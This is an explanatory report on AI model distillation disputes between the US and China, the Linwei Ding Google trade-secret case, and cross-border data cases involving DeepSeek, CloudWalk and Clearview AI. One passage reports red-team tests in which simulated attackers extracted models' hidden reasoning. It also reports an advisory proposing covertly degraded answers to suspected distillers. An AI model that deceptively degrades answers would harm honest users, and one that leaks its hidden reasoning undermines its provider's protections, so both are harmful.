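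The advisory also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. Paying for the answers would add little to that figure. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-sized Claude Sonnet models in 2025. At that price, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, and DeepSeek's 0.3 billion would cost $4,500. A distiller saves mainly on the research, failed experiments and expert labour that made the teacher model good enough to learn from. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure also excludes its own earlier research.

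### China's reply and the charge of double standards

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September, the day after the advisory. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, it called the accusation baseless and said distillation is a neutral method that companies use worldwide. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies and their unfair terms, including bans on users in certain countries. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

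The Commerce Ministry also said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models. In July it had pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups were urging their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*. Americans do use these models, but objecting to Chinese distillation is a double standard only if the two situations are alike. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi, whereas using GPT or Claude in the same way is prohibited. The ministry also did not address the fraudulent accounts in its reply.

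American companies are more vulnerable to the charge that they too trained on other people's work without permission. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, set Anthropic's complaint beside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay over pirated books. The book authors had a stronger case in one respect, because they held copyrights and Anthropic probably holds none in Claude's answers. Anthropic can reply that it had a contract with its users and that the distillers compete with it directly. American courts do treat direct competition as important, as in the ruling against ROSS Intelligence, which built a rival to Westlaw.

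On 1 September, in the New York Times case, the Justice Department defended American companies' training on copyrighted texts. On 8 September, the security agencies issued an advisory condemning Chinese companies for training on American models' answers. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the advisory concerns breaches of contract, which the department did not defend. But the government judged both the newspaper's loss and the AI companies' loss by the effect on American leadership in AI.

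### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but none of the three estimated how much distillation had contributed.

Most specialists who have written about the subject are closer to the second view. Beren thinks the effect is oversold and that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Sequoia Capital says Chinese labs have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong pretrained models. The blog Interconnected predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own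 data. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that good open-weight models can now serve as teachers too. Chinese developers could therefore keep distilling without using Claude or GPT.

Wildeford, by contrast, argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefits of distillation accumulate. AI increasingly helps to develop AI, so a company that distils today's best model has a better starting point for building the next one. Meanwhile, American companies have to earn back billions in training costs from customers who can switch to a cheaper copy.

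The best evidence is the reported delays at Chinese companies after American companies tightened their defences. Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, one person told Reuters. Another source said the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot, which has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Both accounts are anonymous, and new restrictions on computing power that took effect in November may also have contributed to the delays. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models, now three to six months, could grow to about nine if distillation becomes still harder.

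A delay of a few months is significant in this industry, but such a short delay is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Z.AI still released an improved smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November.

### Rivalry and other motives

Rivalry between the two countries helps to explain why Chinese companies distil American models. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so computing power is scarce there. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. But training a model once on 32 billion tokens takes roughly a five-hundredth of the computing power needed to train it on 14.8 trillion. At the smaller scale, scarce chips probably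 encourage distillation more than they prevent it.

Companies would also have commercial reasons to distil even if states were not rivals. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industry. The food-delivery company Meituan, for example, worked with university researchers who used GPT-4o to help train a small model to coordinate programming tasks. The researchers published their methods, which suggests they did not see themselves as stealing secrets for their country. Official documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. For national security reasons, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. If the rivalry ended, Chinese companies might be able to buy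 access, but Anthropic's terms would still forbid them to train a competing model on Claude's answers.

American companies present distillation mainly as a security problem. OpenAI warns in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a student model can acquire a teacher's skill at cyberattacks without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse harmful requests. Any capable model without safeguards poses this danger, including one that a company trained entirely on its own data. The companies also worry about losing customers to cheaper imitations, which would concern them whatever country the imitators came from. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets distillation as an issue that Washington has used to unite Congress and the administration behind a common policy on China.

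### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation in spring 2026. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. OpenAI reported that simulated attackers recovered its models' hidden reasoning 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, but 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. The security agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but honest customers who are wrongly suspected would then receive worse answers without knowing it.

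The White House formally took up the issue on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said these let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar reported that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

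That month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. His bill would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, and consider sanctions against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the House committee on China also wanted the Commerce Department to treat such copying as industrial espionage, and wanted cases referred to prosecutors. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that export controls still did not cover unauthorised distillation. Lawmakers have since made more progress on hardware. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill.

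When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment, according to a US official. In September, China's Commerce Ministry offered further dialogue and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

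China's own rules do not clearly permit distillation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax all helped to draft the national standard under which developers should not collect data from websites that forbid automated copying. The standard does not clearly cover the answers of a foreign chatbot, but the principle is similar. Chinese developers seem unsure what is allowed. According to one of Reuters's sources, they have asked the industry ministry in recent months where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins.

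## The theft of AI trade secrets from Google

A company that distils a rival's model uses only the model's outputs, but an employee can copy the designs of the chips and software that trained it. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying such designs in May 2022, while he was looking for work in China, and continued while he looked for investors there. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Seven months later Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. The case is useful evidence of motive because the court had to decide separately whether Ding stole and whether he meant to help a state.

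### What Ding took

Modern AI models are too large to train on one chip, so engineers link thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for these supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the stolen secrets fall into seven categories. Three concern Google's own chips, called TPUs, and the machines and software built around them. Two concern Google's systems for graphics chips bought from another company, and the other two concern a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None covers a trained model or its training data, so the files could have helped someone build a data centre for AI, but not copy Google's Gemini model.

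Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A Google security employee testified that this stripped out information its monitoring software relied on. According to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, Ding transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, and prosecutors identified trade secrets in 105 of them.

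Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not secret. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their claim that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. The lawyers also said Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors replied that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". Files can save years of work even if they are not enough to copy a whole system, and the jury accepted that these were trade secrets.

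### Two start-ups in China

The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, traces Ding's plans to August 2020, when he began talking to a Chinese recruiter. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies without success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience with graphics chips.

In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. Ding uploaded his first 129 files that month. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and stock. When the chairman later asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. He therefore roughly understood the legal distinction while he was copying the documents.

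After ChatGPT came out, the two men planned a supercomputer for training language models and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million. Several large investment firms turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. Prosecutors said he set up a false email account in the name of a Google vice-president to give himself a reference. At an investor event in Beijing that November, he promised in his slides to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

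Google learned of the presentation a month later from an outside tip. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### Theft and economic espionage in US law

Prosecutors first charged Ding with theft alone, in March 2024. In February 2025 they added economic espionage, so that he faced seven counts of each offence, one for every category of secrets. The two offences differ in what the thief must intend or know:

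| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | anyone except the owner | a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent |
| Kind of benefit | economic | any, including strategic or reputational |
| Harm to the owner | the thief must intend or know of it | not part of the offence |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

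Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored the theft and he had disclosed nothing. Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). An engineer who steals a chip design to give to a Chinese ministry commits economic espionage even if nobody asked for it and the FBI catches him before he hands it over. If he steals it to start a company in Shanghai, he commits only theft, unless he intends or knows that the government will benefit.

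Chhabria also held that a benefit to China as a country was not enough. Otherwise almost any theft that helped a Chinese AI company could count as espionage, because the government wants the whole industry to grow.

### The evidence about the Chinese government

Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that his product would help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". The Chinese government sponsors such programmes to attract people who work in research and development abroad, and offers them salaries, research money or laboratory space. The FBI warns that these programmes encourage theft, but applying to one does not show that a person has stolen anything.

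Ding had also quoted national policy to potential investors, including an article in the Interim Measures of 2023 that encourages innovation in AI chips and algorithms. Zhisuan planned to sell its services to government agencies and universities. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he meant to benefit two government-controlled entities by helping with a supercomputer and custom chips.

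The difficulty for prosecutors was the order of events:

| Date | What Ding did with the files | His dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | begins uploading | talks to Rongshu, a private company |
| April–May 2023 | stops regular uploads | seeks private investors, then applies to MiraclePlus |
| November 2023 | | discusses money and computing power with Lingang Group, a state-owned company, and meets officials in Chongqing |
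| December 2023 | downloads the files to his own computer | applies to the talent programme |

Nearly all the evidence about the state dates from autumn 2023, months after the uploads for which the jury convicted him. Prosecutors replied that he could have planned to work with state bodies from the start, which Judge Chhabria called "too great a leap". Prosecutors also argued that the December downloads were a further theft, committed when his interest in state partners was plain. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same files twice, and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the judge did not think prosecutors had made this argument to the jury.

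The acquittal therefore means only that prosecutors had not proved that Ding wanted to help the government, or knew it would benefit, at the time of the theft they charged. It leaves open whether he wanted to help the government by December 2023.

### The sentence, two appeals and sanctions

The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. Judge Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. Ding's fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according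 to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

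On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. It used a law that targets foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* dates the law's first use to February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools and its associates. To impose these sanctions, the department does not have to convince a jury or show that a foreign government was meant to benefit. The administration could therefore treat the theft as a national security matter two months after a judge had found the link to the Chinese state unproved.

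The sanctions mainly affect MiraclePlus, because Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment alleges that Ding transferred 7% of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. Both accounts could be true if the affiliate never paid. China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

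### Orders, rewards or ambition

The public record contains no sign that a Chinese official told Ding to take anything. Ding found his own contacts through a recruiter and had trouble getting anyone to hire or fund him. In a state-directed case, by contrast, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, recruited an engineer at GE Aviation and asked for specific technical information about jet engines. An American jury convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage in 2021.

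State rewards are a more plausible influence. Ding told the founder of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if the founder also took part. China's wish to catch up in AI probably made such offers more likely, and Ding may have expected them when he began copying. But he first pursued a salary, shares and private investors. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria wrote in June 2026 that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. A year earlier, Chhabria had doubted that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese state "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity" it provided.

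Ding appealed to national policy much as OpenAI appealed to competition with China when it asked the White House to protect fair use. Both told officials or investors that helping them would help the country. Such statements are good evidence of what the listeners wanted to hear, but weaker evidence of the speakers' motives.

The rivalry more clearly influenced the American government's response. After the verdict, an FBI official described Ding's crime as part of a "high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence". According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the case is a serious but ordinary theft case without the espionage counts.

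### Theft between American companies

Google had lost secrets to an engineer before. Anthony Levandowski worked on its self-driving cars and took confidential files when he left in 2016 to found a start-up, which Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In August 2020, Judge William Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's pirated books, sentenced him to 18 months in prison (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). According to the US Department of Justice, Alsup called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

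More recent disputes concern language models. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying secrets about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly hiring xAI employees to obtain such secrets, which OpenAI denied. These lawsuits are weaker evidence than a guilty plea, but the alleged motive is the same, since a competitor will pay well for what an engineer knows and files contain more of it than the engineer can remember.

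Most of Ding's incentive would therefore exist without any rivalry between states. Moving to China adds to it, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Levandowski stayed within reach of the American courts, whereas Ding would probably have escaped them if the FBI had arrived two days later.

### The China Initiative and the charge of bias

Officials present cases like Ding's as part of a pattern of Chinese theft. The best-known effort to prosecute such theft was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both offences in Ding's case. In many of the other cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding, including places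 in talent programmes, from American universities or grant agencies. Nearly 90% of all the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics as mostly failures. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. In one of the initiative's first espionage cases, prosecutors accused the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of taking secrets from the American company Micron. Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets* reports that a judge cleared Fujian Jinhua of all charges in 2024.

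The prosecutions also frightened people who had done nothing wrong. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. But if even a few leading AI researchers left for China, the United States could lose more knowledge than the prosecutions protected.

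The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, acknowledged that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. He said that he had found no decision based on prejudice in his review, and that the department would keep countering espionage by the Chinese government.

Ding's case revived the argument. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Prosecutor Casey Boome had told the jurors that wanting to help China succeed was not a crime, but building a business on stolen technology was. Levandowski's prosecution supports Boome on the theft charges,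 since he came to prosecutors' attention for taking Google's files to an American competitor. Chhabria's suspicion fits the espionage charges better, because prosecutors added them nearly a year after the theft charges and could not prove them.

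## Personal data taken across borders: DeepSeek, CloudWalk and Clearview AI

People whose photographs or chatbot conversations end up in another country often never find out, and their own regulator may have little power over the company that holds the data. They often have less recourse than Google, which could call in the FBI when it learned that Linwei Ding had copied its files. DeepSeek sent its users' conversations to China. CloudWalk, a Chinese company, agreed to supply Zimbabwe with facial recognition and reportedly wanted Zimbabwean faces in return. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from billions of online photographs.

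The GDPR applies to a company with no office in the European Union if the company offers goods or services to people there, or if its use of their data relates to monitoring their behaviour. Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. DeepSeek and Clearview have both argued that these rules do not apply to them.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters, notes that the company, according to its privacy policy, stored users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China. Italy's data protection authority wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January to ask what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply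 to it.

In its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante found that the GDPR applied to DeepSeek because the company was still offering its service in Italy. The app was no longer available there, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The Garante also found that DeepSeek had not told users clearly what it did with their data or on what legal ground, had not appointed a representative in the EU, and had not answered the authority's main questions. It held that storing the data in China breached the duty to keep it secure, but based this finding only on the servers' location and described no misuse of the data.

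The authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop using the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation. The order has no end date, and the authority does not appear to have announced the investigation's outcome by December 2026.

Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users that its answers might be false. It closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments, including a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window (AGCM, 2026). These commitments make it hard for DeepSeek to maintain that it does not serve Italians.

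Italy had taken similar action against an American company in March 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. The main difference was that OpenAI negotiated, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated DeepSeek in more detail. DeepSeek launched there on 15 January 2025 and suspended new downloads a month later, after acknowledging that it had neglected Korean privacy rules. In findings published on 24 April, the commission said DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

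One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It received details of users' devices and networks, along with everything they typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that this did not require sending whole conversations, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

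The commission estimated that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users. RFA also reports about 50,000 users a day over one month, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million. If the commission calculated the figure this way, it counted a person 30 times if they used the chatbot every day, and the number of different people was much smaller.

DeepSeek also used conversations to train its models, as other AI companies do, but gave Koreans no way to refuse until it added an opt-out on 17 March. In its privacy policy, the company had also claimed the right to record the rhythm of users' typing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek said it had never collected such data anywhere and had written the clause while still designing the service.

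The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the conversations it had sent to Volcano, find a legal basis for transfers and publish a policy in Korean. Such recommendations are not binding, but a company that accepts them within ten days must carry them out as if they were an order. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The new policy named the four recipients and let users refuse the transfers, but the commission had not yet verified that DeepSeek had deleted the old conversations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The entry *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* in Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

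South Korea was not especially hard on DeepSeek. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had done so without telling or asking its users. The commission had inspected six major AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The commission can also do much more than make recommendations. In a January 2025 decision about the Korean payment service Kakao Pay, it ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. It later announced a record fine of 624.7 billion won (roughly $400 million) against Coupang, the country's best-known online retailer, over data breaches. Coupang's breaches were a different kind of failure, but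 the fine shows that the commission does not reserve its heaviest penalties for Chinese companies.

### DeepSeek in Germany

Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data out of the EU only if the data remain about as well protected as they are inside the EU. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet this condition, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* quotes Kamp's reasons: Chinese authorities have far-reaching access to data held by Chinese companies, and users have no effective legal remedy in China. Because the GDPR condition concerns how well data are protected, she did not have to show that any official had read a German user's conversations.

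Kamp turned to Apple and Google because fining a company with no office in Germany would have achieved little. On 27 June, according to Information Security Buzz, she reported the app to both as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 requires platforms to examine such reports promptly but leaves the decision to them. Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025), an article on a small news site, indicates that Google refused. If that is right, the German case has led to a finding of illegality but has not got the app blocked.

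The European Union has used similar reasoning against the United States. In 2020 its highest court struck down an arrangement for sending data there, partly because American intelligence agencies had too much access and Europeans had too little legal protection. The two sides have since agreed on a replacement, which allows American companies that sign up to receive European data. China has no such agreement, so DeepSeek has to prove for itself that the data are safe from the Chinese state, which it probably cannot do.

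### Security bans on DeepSeek

Several governments have banned DeepSeek from official devices or told their staff not to use it. Australia and Taiwan did so in February 2025 and the Czech Republic in July. These bans protect government information, and a government can impose one without finding that the company has broken any law. They don't stop ordinary users from installing the app. The Dutch ban for civil servants is based on a policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes, which concerns the Chinese state's conduct more than DeepSeek's. India's finance ministry, by contrast, asked its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT for official work.

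In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives alleged that DeepSeek channels Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to the state-owned company China Mobile. The Italian, Korean and German regulators objected to transfers without consent and to the access that Chinese law gives the authorities, but they did not find that DeepSeek channels data to the Party.

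Rivalry between states therefore explains the security bans better than it explains DeepSeek's conduct. The company corrected its faults in South Korea within weeks, which suggests that it had launched hurriedly, without checking local law. It may have hurried to catch up with OpenAI, whose models it allegedly distilled, but any start-up with a suddenly popular app would also have had reason to hurry. Nothing in the regulators' findings indicates that Beijing asked for the data.

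### CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe

In March 2018 CloudWalk, a facial recognition company based in Guangzhou, signed a strategic cooperation agreement with Zimbabwe's government. Chinese newspapers reported that the company would supply security technology for airports and stations and help build a national database of faces. They presented the project as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

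That July, Foreign Policy magazine reported that Zimbabwe would share millions of citizens' faces with CloudWalk, which would use them to make its system better at recognising people with darker skin. The agreement therefore became a standard example of a rich country's AI industry taking data from a poorer one. But the reports describe what the two sides planned, and neither has published the agreement. The public evidence does not establish whether Zimbabwe sent any pictures to China, how many, or whose, although some accounts treat the transfer as completed.

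The legal basis was the government's own consent. Zimbabwe had no comprehensive data protection law in 2018, so people had little protection if the state decided to hand over their pictures. Parliament passed such a law in 2021, with limits on sending data abroad, but no regulator is known to have examined the CloudWalk agreement. The United States put CloudWalk on a trade blacklist in May 2020 for its alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, not for the Zimbabwe agreement.

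### Why a system needs varied faces

A facial recognition system turns each picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train it on several pictures of each of many people, and it adjusts itself until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. After training, it reports a match whenever the distance between two vectors is below a chosen threshold.

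A system trained almost entirely on Chinese faces learns the differences that best separate Chinese people from one another. These may be less useful for telling Zimbabweans apart, so the vectors of two strangers in Harare can end up close together. If the system has a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking one person for another, police who search for a suspect in a database of 5 million people will get about 5 innocent people. If the chance is twenty times as high for Zimbabweans, they will get about 100. The police can reduce that number by demanding a closer match, but the system will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

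Differences of this size are realistic. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Many algorithms did badly on East Asian faces, but several developed in China did well on them. The institute did not examine the cause, but one would expect this pattern if developers train mostly on faces from their own country.

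Images of African faces would therefore have improved CloudWalk's product, though perhaps by less than press reports implied. A national register often contains only one picture of each person. A system can use such pictures to learn to tell different people apart, and engineers can use them to measure its errors, but the system can't learn from them how one person's face changes with age, light or angle.

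CloudWalk's most direct motive was commercial, since a company that wants to sell surveillance systems to African governments needs those systems to work on Africans. China's wish to lead in AI and gain influence abroad probably made the agreement easier to reach. The national and commercial aims coincide so closely that it is impossible to tell from the public record how much each contributed. Weak data protection law also mattered, because CloudWalk could hardly have made the same agreement with an EU government.

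### How Clearview built its database

Clearview's programs search public web pages for faces, copy every picture they find and compute a vector for each. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns similar faces and links to the pages they came from. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the British Upper Tribunal's summary of its ruling, puts the database at tens of billions of images. Clearview claims more than 60 billion, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb.

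Nobody in the pictures gave consent. Clearview argues that the images are "publicly available" and emphasises that its customers use them to investigate murders, fraud and crimes against children. Public availability is a weak defence under the GDPR, which also protects data posted in public. Clearview also argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it does no business in the EU.

Police value the system because it can identify a person who has never been arrested and whose picture is in no official file. But a search through billions of faces can also easily find someone who merely resembles the suspect. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, where investigators had relied on a Clearview match. Reid, who said he had never been to Louisiana, spent about six days in jail.

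### The European fines

Regulators in six European countries have ruled against Clearview. The table draws on the regulators' notices and on *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a record of the cases by the campaign group Privacy International.

| Country | Decision | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | December 2021, October 2022, May 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Clearview sent no proof that it had complied |
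| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | unpaid in April 2025, with Italians' data still on Clearview's servers |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | unpaid |
| Austria | May 2023 | none | an order to erase the data of the person who complained |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview did not object, and so lost its right to appeal |

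Clearview AI's fines in EU countries total €95.7 million. The Dutch authority threatened up to €5.1 million more if the company did not stop the violations, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Clearview has so far paid none of the fines. The company called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and … unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor.

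### The British appeal

Clearview went to court only in Britain. In October 2023 a tribunal decided that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had no power to fine Clearview because the company served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision two years later. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

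Suppose a woman in Leeds appears in a picture on a friend's public page. Clearview copies it, and a year later a police force in Texas uploads a similar face and receives the link. Clearview argues that the police may be monitoring the woman but Clearview is not, and that the law covers only companies that monitor people themselves. The Upper Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that automatically collecting and sorting pictures so that someone can later use them to profile a person can count as monitoring, and that the law also covers a company whose work relates to its customers' monitoring. The Commissioner has cited Clearview's advertising, which offered "intelligence about human activities and behavioral trends", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

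Clearview also argues that British law should not interfere with the work of foreign governments. Its lawyer told the court that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies and that the rest also work in law enforcement or national security. The campaign group Privacy International, which joined the case on the Commissioner's side, replied that only states can claim this protection, not the companies they buy from (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If Clearview wins on this point, a company could collect pictures of everyone in Britain without following British privacy law, as long as it sold them only to foreign governments.

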